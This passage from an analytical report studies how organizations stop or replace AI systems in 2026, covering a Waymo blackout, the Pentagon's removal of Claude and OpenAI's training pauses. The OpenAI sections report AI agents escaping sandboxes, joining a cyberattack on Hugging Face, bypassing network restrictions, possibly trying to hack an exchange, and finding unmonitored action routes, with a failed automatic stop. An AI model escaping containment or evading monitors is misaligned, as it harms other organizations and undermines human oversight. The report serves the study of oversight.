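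The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also regulates robotaxis, adopted new rules in April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local officials can electronically order driverless cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* adds that the vehicles must have a manual override.

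The two-minute rule works only for cars that can move. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that on 4 July, three days after the rule took effect, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. A remote agent cannot move a car with a flat battery, so somebody has to go there and move it.

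Regulators still have to decide how much proof of preparedness to demand. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to show that it can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that match the size of the fleet and are tested in exercises with local agencies. Waymo told the CPUC that the stoppage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking to address. That is hard to reconcile with the delayed ambulance, especially as the company is growing. By August 2026 it had cars on the road in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

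### Carrying passengers and clearing the road

Waymo had taken on the function of carrying passengers. Its cars also created a second function, clearing the road when they stalled.

Waymo could stop carrying passengers for most of a day because other drivers could carry them. Tyler Cervini, who needed to get to the airport after his train station closed, told Fortune that he took an Uber, although its driver had to swerve through five Waymo cars to reach him. Waymo didn't need its own drivers on standby, so an assessment that looked only at its staff would have underestimated how easily the city could do without its service.

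Waymo doesn't control those substitutes, and they may not last. If robotaxis carried nearly everyone, few human drivers would be left to call. Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told Axios that California should limit self-driving cars to 5% of the state's rideshare vehicles. He would benefit from such a limit, but it would also keep human drivers available as an alternative. It could also lead to more injuries, since Waymo claims its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. Substitutes can also fail at the same time as the robotaxis. The same blackout forced the city's trains and light rail to cut service, so public transport was less help than usual.

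The city could tolerate blocked roads for only minutes, and the only outside help in clearing them came from tow trucks and from first responders who had other emergencies to deal with. Firefighters faced with a stalled car first try hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but that by February 2026 they had done this only in training. Part of the burden of stopping Waymo's fleet fell on the city, and Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs its emergency department, complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".

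A company could build this capability with far fewer people than it would need to drive the taxis. If each of the 64 retrievals that Waymo reported took one crew 45 minutes, including travel, the work would total 48 hours, which eight crews could do in six hours. Keeping all the cars in service with human drivers would have taken more than 800 people. In practice, the company would need more than eight crews, because cars stall in groups, gridlock delays the crews too, and an ambulance can't wait 45 minutes. Even so, a few dozen trained people would have made a large difference.

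For carrying passengers, the city needed Waymo to have only shutdown capability. Requiring the company to keep 800 drivers in practice would have wasted money. The city also needed Waymo to have a narrow operational capability for clearing the road, which meant having people who could reach a stalled car quickly and drive it out of the way.

A power cut triggered the stoppage, and the outage was short enough that Waymo had the same system back in service the next day without rebuilding anything. A stoppage caused by a fault in the AI, such as drift, would have been a harder test. When regulators lose confidence in a robotaxi company, passengers may lose its service permanently. Regulators revoked the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and Cruise eventually shut down.

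Drift would also make the road much harder to clear. On 20 December, Waymo's software got most of the stopped cars moving again. If the driving software itself were at fault, people might not trust it to move the cars. Eight crews taking 45 minutes per car would then need about 78 hours to retrieve all 829.

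## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

After the December blackout, Waymo had the same cars and software back in service within a day. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had the harder job of permanently removing an AI model that its staff were using in a war and moving the work to other companies' models. This took about seven months.

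### The dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered that it would not let a supplier restrict the lawful use of a critical capability, according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026).

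The Pentagon first tried redirection, in the sense used for the insurer, because it wanted to keep Claude running under different rules. But only Anthropic could retrain the model, and changing the contract required Anthropic's consent. When the company refused, the Pentagon could accept the restrictions or find another provider.

### The order to remove it

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on them six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit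 Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The detailed instructions came in a memo from Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it to 6 March, while the California court gives 5 March. Davies told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 2 September if CBS News' date is right. Contractors had the same deadline to remove them from their Pentagon work.

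Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative, and the unit had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. Some exemption was sensible for work that could not safely stop. But only units without a backup could qualify, so the rule gave units no reason to keep a second model or trained staff ready.

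### Halting Claude

Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the first day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI, so the function stopped there along with the use of the provider's models.

The Pentagon could presumably have blocked access just as fast, but it was using Claude in the war with Iran. According to CBS News, the model's main task was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports and summarize them faster than a human analyst could. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, compares this to using a chatbot and says that Claude had no connection to weapons. The harm from switching it off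 would have come from late or missing analysis, rather than from a weapon left out of control.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, raised a different concern in a memo of 2 March, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that a deployed model doesn't change on its own. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

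The changeover was much safer because Anthropic lacked the power to cut off the Pentagon during a dispute, which a supplier has when it runs the model on its own computers. Anthropic had also repeatedly offered to help move the work elsewhere.

Anthropic argued in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to supply it for up to six more months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two positions can be consistent, because in the earlier worked example people did best to keep a drifted AI running while they rebuilt if an outage would have been worse. But this reasoning is less convincing for the danger Michael described, because a supplier that wanted to sabotage military operations would have had its best opportunity during those months.

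### Minutes for the model, months for the rest

Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a 19 March article, which Air Force Times carried. That article and *Scientific American*'s interviews together give the best breakdown of what it takes to remove Claude, although they include figures only for the quickest and slowest parts.

| Part of the cost | Estimate or evidence | Who gave it |
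|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model | Minutes | Scientific American, which also quotes a source close to Palantir calling it "simple" |
| Recertifying systems | 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one | Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, in Air Force Times |
| Rewriting prompts and workflows | No figure, but Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software | A person familiar with the matter, in Air Force Times |
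| Retraining people | Much longer than the swap | Scientific American |
| Lost output | No figure, but staff did some data searches by hand in Excel | An unnamed official, in Air Force Times |

Palantir hosted Claude on the military's classified networks. Its Maven Smart System collects intelligence, including satellite images and drone footage, and helps officers choose targets. A language model takes in text or images and returns text, so software like Maven can usually send its requests to a different model with few changes, which makes the swap itself quick.

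The slow part of replacing Claude is redoing the work that people had adjusted to it. Suppose an analyst has built an automated workflow in which Claude reads 500 reports, lists every truck they mention with a place and a time, and passes the list to a mapping program. A new model might give local times where Claude gave Greenwich time. The mapping program would still run, but it would put the trucks in the wrong places at the wrong hours. Somebody would have to notice the error, rewrite the prompt and test the workflow again.

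Small differences add up over many steps. In an invented example, a workflow has ten steps, and each has a 98% chance of working unchanged with the new model. About 18% of such workflows would fail at one or more steps. Staff wouldn't know in advance which ones, so they would have to test them all. The department's developers had also built agents to search large amounts of data, and the developers told Reuters' sources they would lose these agents in the move.

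Security approval takes longer still. A replacement model has to pass strict reviews before anyone may connect it to a classified system, and Kahn says that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Yet the whole removal took about seven months, well under Saunders's lower figure. His estimate may have applied only to the most difficult systems, or officials may have approved the new models faster than usual. If they saved time by checking less, some errors that they would have caught will show up later.

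Kahn also worries about errors during retraining. People who used Claude for months had learned which of its answers needed a second look. A new model makes different mistakes, so for a while its users will check carefully for the old ones and miss the new ones. A department could meet its deadline and still let these mistakes through without ever measuring them.

The evidence on lost output is thin. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an official said in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the limits of the department's general AI platform, which did not let people build agents or connect the AI to their email. We can't tell how much of the difference came from losing Claude.

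#### Costs to other organizations

The removal also affected private companies. Trade associations told the California court that contractors had lost contracts and seen their "workflows thrown into disarray". But Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue.

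As with the insurer, whether the total was acceptable depends on whose losses count. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. It called the financial risk to Anthropic "relatively contained" compared with the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war.

### Users who held on to Claude

Many of the people who had to carry out the order did not want to. One contractor told Reuters that the department's career IT staff hated the change because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. The contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

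Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows, according to a Pentagon technologist. The chief information officer of a federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors were considering removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

Delay could be rational for an individual manager. Suppose moving a system off Claude costs 10, moving it back costs 6, and there is an even chance of a settlement before the deadline that would make the manager want Claude back. Moving immediately costs 13 on average (10 plus half of 6), while waiting costs 5 (half of 10). Even if a last-minute move cost twice as much, waiting would cost only 10 on average. But if every manager waits and no settlement comes, the whole department reaches its deadline with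 most of the work undone.

An organization's power to replace a provider therefore depends partly on people who prefer the old one. The Pentagon could at least threaten their careers. At a company whose staff have similar doubts about a replacement, a four-month plan may take much longer, even if the new system is ready on the first day.

### When did the removal end?

Michael said in June that the transition was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. On 10 September he told reporters that it was about 90% complete for classified systems and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not explain what either figure measured. If the two are roughly comparable, the last third of the work took about as long as the first two-thirds.

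On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk received the same statement and reported it on 6 October. The statement came about a month after Davies's deadline, though MeriTalk had given the final date for removal as 29 September. In its report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC found no explanation for the delay. Exemptions and the users who hoped for a settlement might each account for some of it.

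Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but former officials and contractors told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week before its statement, including in Maven, for intelligence and for operations against Iran. The main Maven software may have changed models early while some users kept working with Claude, but neither account settles this. Kahn told the BBC that the time the switch took showed these models are "not just plug and play".

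It is also unclear whether the removal was complete. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding security flaws in software. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it that month. When a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities," and ruled out supply-chain work and the uses Anthropic had refused, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This claim is narrower than the October statement and does not rule out uses such as cybersecurity.

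### The new suppliers

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The department also signed contracts with Google and xAI. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that Palantir was using models from all three companies. He said it was also using open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that people who build applications on Palantir's platform choose the model themselves.

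Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and found Grok much faster than either. Neither is neutral, since Palantir sells Maven and Michael was defending his own decision. The complaints in March came from people who had lost, or were about to lose, a tool they liked. The models also improved during those seven months, so users could have preferred Claude in March and ChatGPT in September. A fair comparison would count the old and new systems' errors on the same intelligence tasks, but neither side has offered one.

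Michael conceded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. If it had already approved a second model, it could have moved urgent work there while it tested others. It would still have had to rewrite prompts and retrain people, but it could have skipped much of the wait for security approval.

European financial firms are already legally required to plan for such an exit. The Pentagon wrote much of its plan after deciding to leave, and had the advantage of an old supplier willing to help.

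### Two courts, two designations

The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair chance to respond. Her ruling also covered the orders telling civilian agencies to stop using Claude.

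On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorized (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law didn't require a bad motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

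The rulings leave the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' defense work, but not to ban it from the whole government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the case was still open in November.

Neither case put the Pentagon's right to change suppliers in doubt. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and even her March order allowed the transition to continue. She objected to the punishment that came with it. But uncertainty about the outcome probably encouraged delay, because for most of the seven months users could reasonably hope that a court or a settlement would bring Claude back.

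### How far the case can be generalized

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from other providers, so the handover was reversible by the rebuilding standard, if a delay of about a month is acceptable. That standard also requires a stated cost. The department set a deadline for removing Claude but gave no budget in the orders, and nobody has shown that the new models do the work equally well. The evidence that the replacement was completed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the cost of reversal was acceptable.

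Claude was easier to replace because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms, and a new supplier only had to offer better ones. Switching to ChatGPT would have helped much less if the Pentagon had wanted to get rid of a fault common to language models, such as inventing facts. Lin noted that the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The terms also changed less than it first appeared. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it later amended its agreement.

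Three other conditions helped:

- People still ran the organization. Officials could order the removal, and staff could test the new models and rewrite the workflows. The department had used the version of Claude built for national security work only since March 2025, so many of them must have remembered how to work without it.
- Rival models existed, and their makers wanted the contract.
- Claude did not resist. It answered requests and had no part in deciding who would supply the department. The resistance came from people who liked using it.

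The case offers very little evidence about operational capability, because the Pentagon never tried to do all of Claude's work by hand. The searches in Excel show that staff could do some of it, but more slowly. Sankar's description of military planning suggests how many more people and how much more time the work might take without AI. He said planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it with AI in four hours.

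If his figures are right, the old method could produce a plan for 1,000 strikes every day if 14 teams of 50 people started on successive days. That would take 700 planners, and each plan would rely on intelligence up to two weeks old. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day in Iran and could prepare the next strike in under four hours. More planners could match the number of strikes but not the speed. Whether the Pentagon has kept its operational capability therefore depends on whether it would accept a slower war with the AI off. Replacing Claude with other models allowed it to avoid that choice.

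## OpenAI's pauses of its own models in 2026

OpenAI trains its own models and decides where they run, so it should be able to stop, change or replace them more easily than the Pentagon, which could not retrain Claude, could with that model. In 2026 OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models twice, although its researchers relied on AI agents every day. The second pause came after an automatic stop failed.

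### The summer pause

In July, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a walled-off computing environment. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that hundreds of these agents took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and began stopping work the same day.

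OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times. The details below come from three of its publications: *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Research acceleration* (2026) and a later post about Astra, the model it was preparing to release.

| When OpenAI stopped it | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The service that gave training runs a place to execute code | After a temporary shutdown, with many more restrictions |
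| Just after the discovery | Advanced models in research clusters, wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet | Job by job, as staff judged each one safe |
| Late July | Reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Job by job, with many jobs still waiting on 18 August |
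| No date given | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |

If OpenAI began holding back the largest run on 20 July, the hold lasted 39 days, longer than the two weeks in most headlines. But smaller training runs continued, and most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test the new safeguards.

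OpenAI imposed the restrictions of 7 August for a separate reason. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* explains that a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was also worried about its models' behaviour, not just their containment. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to the newsletter thezvi.

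#### What the pause cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a figure for either. It estimates that its expanded monitoring, which will continue after the pause, uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

The best figures are for the week after 7 August, when the computing power OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed. Its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that the other models had been using almost three times as much computing power as the Astra class, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

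So the restrictions left very little equipment idle. The research may still have suffered a good deal, because researchers had presumably been using Astra where they expected it to be most useful, and the substitute experiments may have taught them less. OpenAI has no comparable figure for how much the researchers learned.

The effect on customers is also hard to measure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, as reported in Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), six days after it restarted the large run. But that run was for future versions of Astra, so the release date doesn't show how much the pause will delay them.

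### The failed stop of 20 September

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions. (OpenAI's incident report gives this date, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September.) An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first succeeded, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

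OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically at that point, but it kept going. This caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

In August, OpenAI said its on-call teams should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. This rule is sensible for a training run, because a mistaken pause wastes a few hours of computing, while a missed escape could harm another company.

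OpenAI's published timings don't show whether the September alert had this priority. If it did, people took about five times as long as the rule allows. Stopping the run at the 30-minute limit would have ended it about 45 minutes after the agent first got through, instead of about 165.

OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the run and a manual stop that worked. But shutdown capability includes a time limit, and on that day OpenAI could not stop the run within 30 minutes. The automatic stop may have delayed the manual one, since a reviewer who expects software to end a run has less reason to end it personally.

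The delay apparently did little damage, and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. But hundreds of agents attacking another company, as happened in July, could do far more damage in two and a half hours.

The earlier worked example showed that having staff ready doesn't help if nobody notices drift. In this case, OpenAI noticed the problem within minutes, and most of the delay came afterwards. An organization that pays for better monitoring therefore also needs to practice stopping the AI. Triggering the automatic stop on an ordinary run, without warning the reviewers, would probably have exposed both the technical fault and the confusion.

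Some American politicians want to require an off switch by law. Stan describes a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the Homeland Security secretary order companies to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A bill by Senator John Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies. Neither bill would have made much difference on 20 September, because OpenAI's staff already had permission to stop the run. An order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two days earlier is more relevant, because it directs state officials to work toward a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

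### From one run to all the most capable models

After ending the run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defenses further. It announced the pause on 25 September and resumed on 1 October.

In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said the pause lasted "11 days", counting from 20 September, when only one run had stopped. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, a Russian report citing NBC News, dates the decision to widen the pause to 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. If that is right, the wider pause lasted about six days.

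Accounts of the pause's scope differ too. According to OpenAI's incident report, the pause on running models covered only "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", where inference means running a trained model. Kahn reports that Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped. Under the report's version, a researcher could still type a question to a model but could not use a coding agent, which needs tools to work.

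OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model whose agent had escaped, and plans a new training run with additional measures to improve the model's behavior, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

Stopping the single run and pausing more widely were both halts, though for the wider pause people had to find and stop many activities instead of one. Abandoning the model and training another is rebuilding, because OpenAI wants a different model to replace it.

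OpenAI could have tried redirection. It said the reward signal in the run "already correctly penalised this behaviour", so further training might have discouraged the agent from repeating it. OpenAI abandoned the run instead and did not explain why. It may have doubted that a penalty would remove the habit, or feared that the model would learn to hide it.

OpenAI had treated a model from the July attack differently. It deactivated and encrypted the model, an internal prototype, and removed researchers' access to it, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI gave no end date for the halt. It never intended to release the prototype, and it could presumably decrypt the files if it wanted the model back.

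Rebuilding was much easier for OpenAI than for the Pentagon. The abandoned model was still in training, so no customers had built workflows around it and nobody had to learn the quirks of a replacement. OpenAI mainly lost the computing and staff time it had already spent on the model, and it gave no figure for that loss.

### Who could wait, and who paid

The work that OpenAI stopped could mostly wait. A stopped training run has a safe state because a developer can save its progress and continue from that point later. Stopping it also doesn't interrupt anyone's insurance payments or water supply. Money and competition mainly determine the tolerable outage for training a future model.

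Customers also kept access to existing products. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products and some other research continued in the summer. tbreak, a technology site, reported that OpenAI kept running its older GPT-5.2 model for customers in the United Arab Emirates. In September, Astra was already on sale and was presumably among the "most capable models". But when OpenAI announced the end of that pause, it referred to training and "internal inference", which suggests that customers could use Astra throughout.

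OpenAI had paused much of the training of new models, but its staff could keep working in the summer because they still had other models to help them, and many of their agents kept running. In mid-August, while many Astra jobs were still waiting, half the researchers were each using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. The average number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

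The September pause was probably a harder test of staff's reliance on AI, because it covered tool use by the most capable models. Staff may have used less capable ones instead. OpenAI hasn't published how much work they completed during the pause, so we can't tell whether they coped well or mostly waited.

OpenAI itself bore the burden of the delays and extra monitoring, but other organizations suffered much of the harm from agents it had failed to stop sooner. The July incident affected Hugging Face and four other services, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

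OpenAI therefore has a weaker reason to halt early than society does, much like the insurer that gains when its agents refuse valid claims. Bad publicity and the prospect of regulation reduce the difference. Still, John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies had shown they could not be trusted to police themselves.

### What outsiders could check

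Nearly all the timings and computing figures come from OpenAI. Its report of a two-and-a-half-hour delay is more believable because the delay is embarrassing to the company, but outsiders still can't confirm that every activity covered by the September pause stopped.

They have found problems that OpenAI had not reported. Kahn writes that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered his questions about it. If Transluce is right, stopping the one run that set off an alert that day may have left other activity running that also needed to be stopped.

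METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

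OpenAI also said it improved its shutdown systems before restarting. A measurement of how long a stop now takes, timed by an outside observer in an unannounced drill, would be more useful.

### Pausing while rivals continue

A company that can withstand one pause may not be able to withstand repeated ones. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for 20 to 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, depending on when the September pause began. The Insider reports that OpenAI expects it may have to pause again.

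Altman wanted the industry to agree on "shared safety standards", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), but OpenAI paused alone, without waiting for them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" and of preparing for similar progress outside OpenAI, in a briefing covered by Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, arguing that one developer's pause could let less careful ones move ahead.

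Whether a company can pause without falling behind therefore depends partly on its lead. Suppose a laboratory is 60 days ahead of its closest rival and makes no progress during a pause. If it pauses for 25 days in every 73 and the rival never does, it will lose its lead in about six months. A laboratory with a 10-day lead would lose it during the first 11-day pause. These invented figures exaggerate the loss, since OpenAI moved computing power to other work. But a company at risk of losing its lead might raise its threshold for pausing or define "most capable models" more narrowly, even if its off switch worked perfectly.

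OpenAI's staff also still did enough of the work to manage a pause. OpenAI says they set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, although by mid-August the research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Attendance was already falling at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, as people asked agents instead, and one team had stopped holding them.

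Restarting already depended partly on AI. Before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its sandboxes, and they found flaws that its staff then had to fix. The company hasn't said whether these agents ran on the models it had paused or on weaker ones. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If it then had to halt all its capable models at once, it would also lose most of its capacity for the security work needed to restart them safely.

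## AI-run organizations that no human staff could replace

OpenAI's staff could still manage a pause in 2026. In an AI-run organization, AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions, while people at most set aims and supervise. Such an organization could grow until no human staff could take over its work. The handover would then be irreversible by the operational standard, which requires that people be able to run the function themselves. It could still be reversible by the rival standard, which accepts another AI as the replacement.

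### How close AI companies are

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February. AI leads a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, meaning it does large parts under close human direction. Claude doesn't yet work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

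METR, the evaluation group that also reviewed OpenAI's systems, later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Other researchers can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted much of the report.

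Anthropic is not yet an AI-run organization. METR found that AI can't, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. But The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that Anthropic also describes a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. People would still set the direction of such a company, but they could not do its work themselves.

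### How many people it would take

At any given time in August, Raj reports, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they all work around the clock, a human staff working 40 hours a week would need

$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 168}{40} = 126{,}000 \text{ people}$$

to put in the same hours. If each agent works five times as fast as a person, the figure is 630,000.

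| Assumption | Staff needed if agents work at human speed | Staff needed if agents work five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are busy all week | 126,000 | 630,000 |
| Agents spend 80% of the time waiting | 25,200 | 126,000 |
| Agents are busy all week, but people take over only 2% of the work | 2,520 | 12,600 |

The first row assumes that an hour of an agent's work is as useful as an hour of a person's, and it leaves out holidays, sickness and the managers a large staff would need. The second row corrects for the time agents spend waiting for people, which is about 80% of their session time at Anthropic, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. This correction may be too large, because the count of 30,000 may already exclude waiting agents. Anthropic warns against equating the agents' hours with useful human work, according to Astera's *В Anthropic доля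 начинающих технических специалистов снизилась до 9%*.

Some of the agents' work is also worth doing only because agents are cheap. A researcher who can have agents try 50 versions of an experiment overnight might try only the best three with human assistants. The 2% in the last row is an invented figure for a reduced service that leaves out everything that can wait. An organization that could hire and train 1,000 people a month would take ten and a half years to reach 126,000 staff, but less than three months to reach the 2,520 needed for the reduced service.

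So whether people could take over doesn't depend only on the number of agents. Somebody also has to decide in advance which 2% of the work matters and find people who can do it. Finding them may be hard in an organization that has used AI from the start, because it has no former staff to rehire.

### The case for keeping people who can take over

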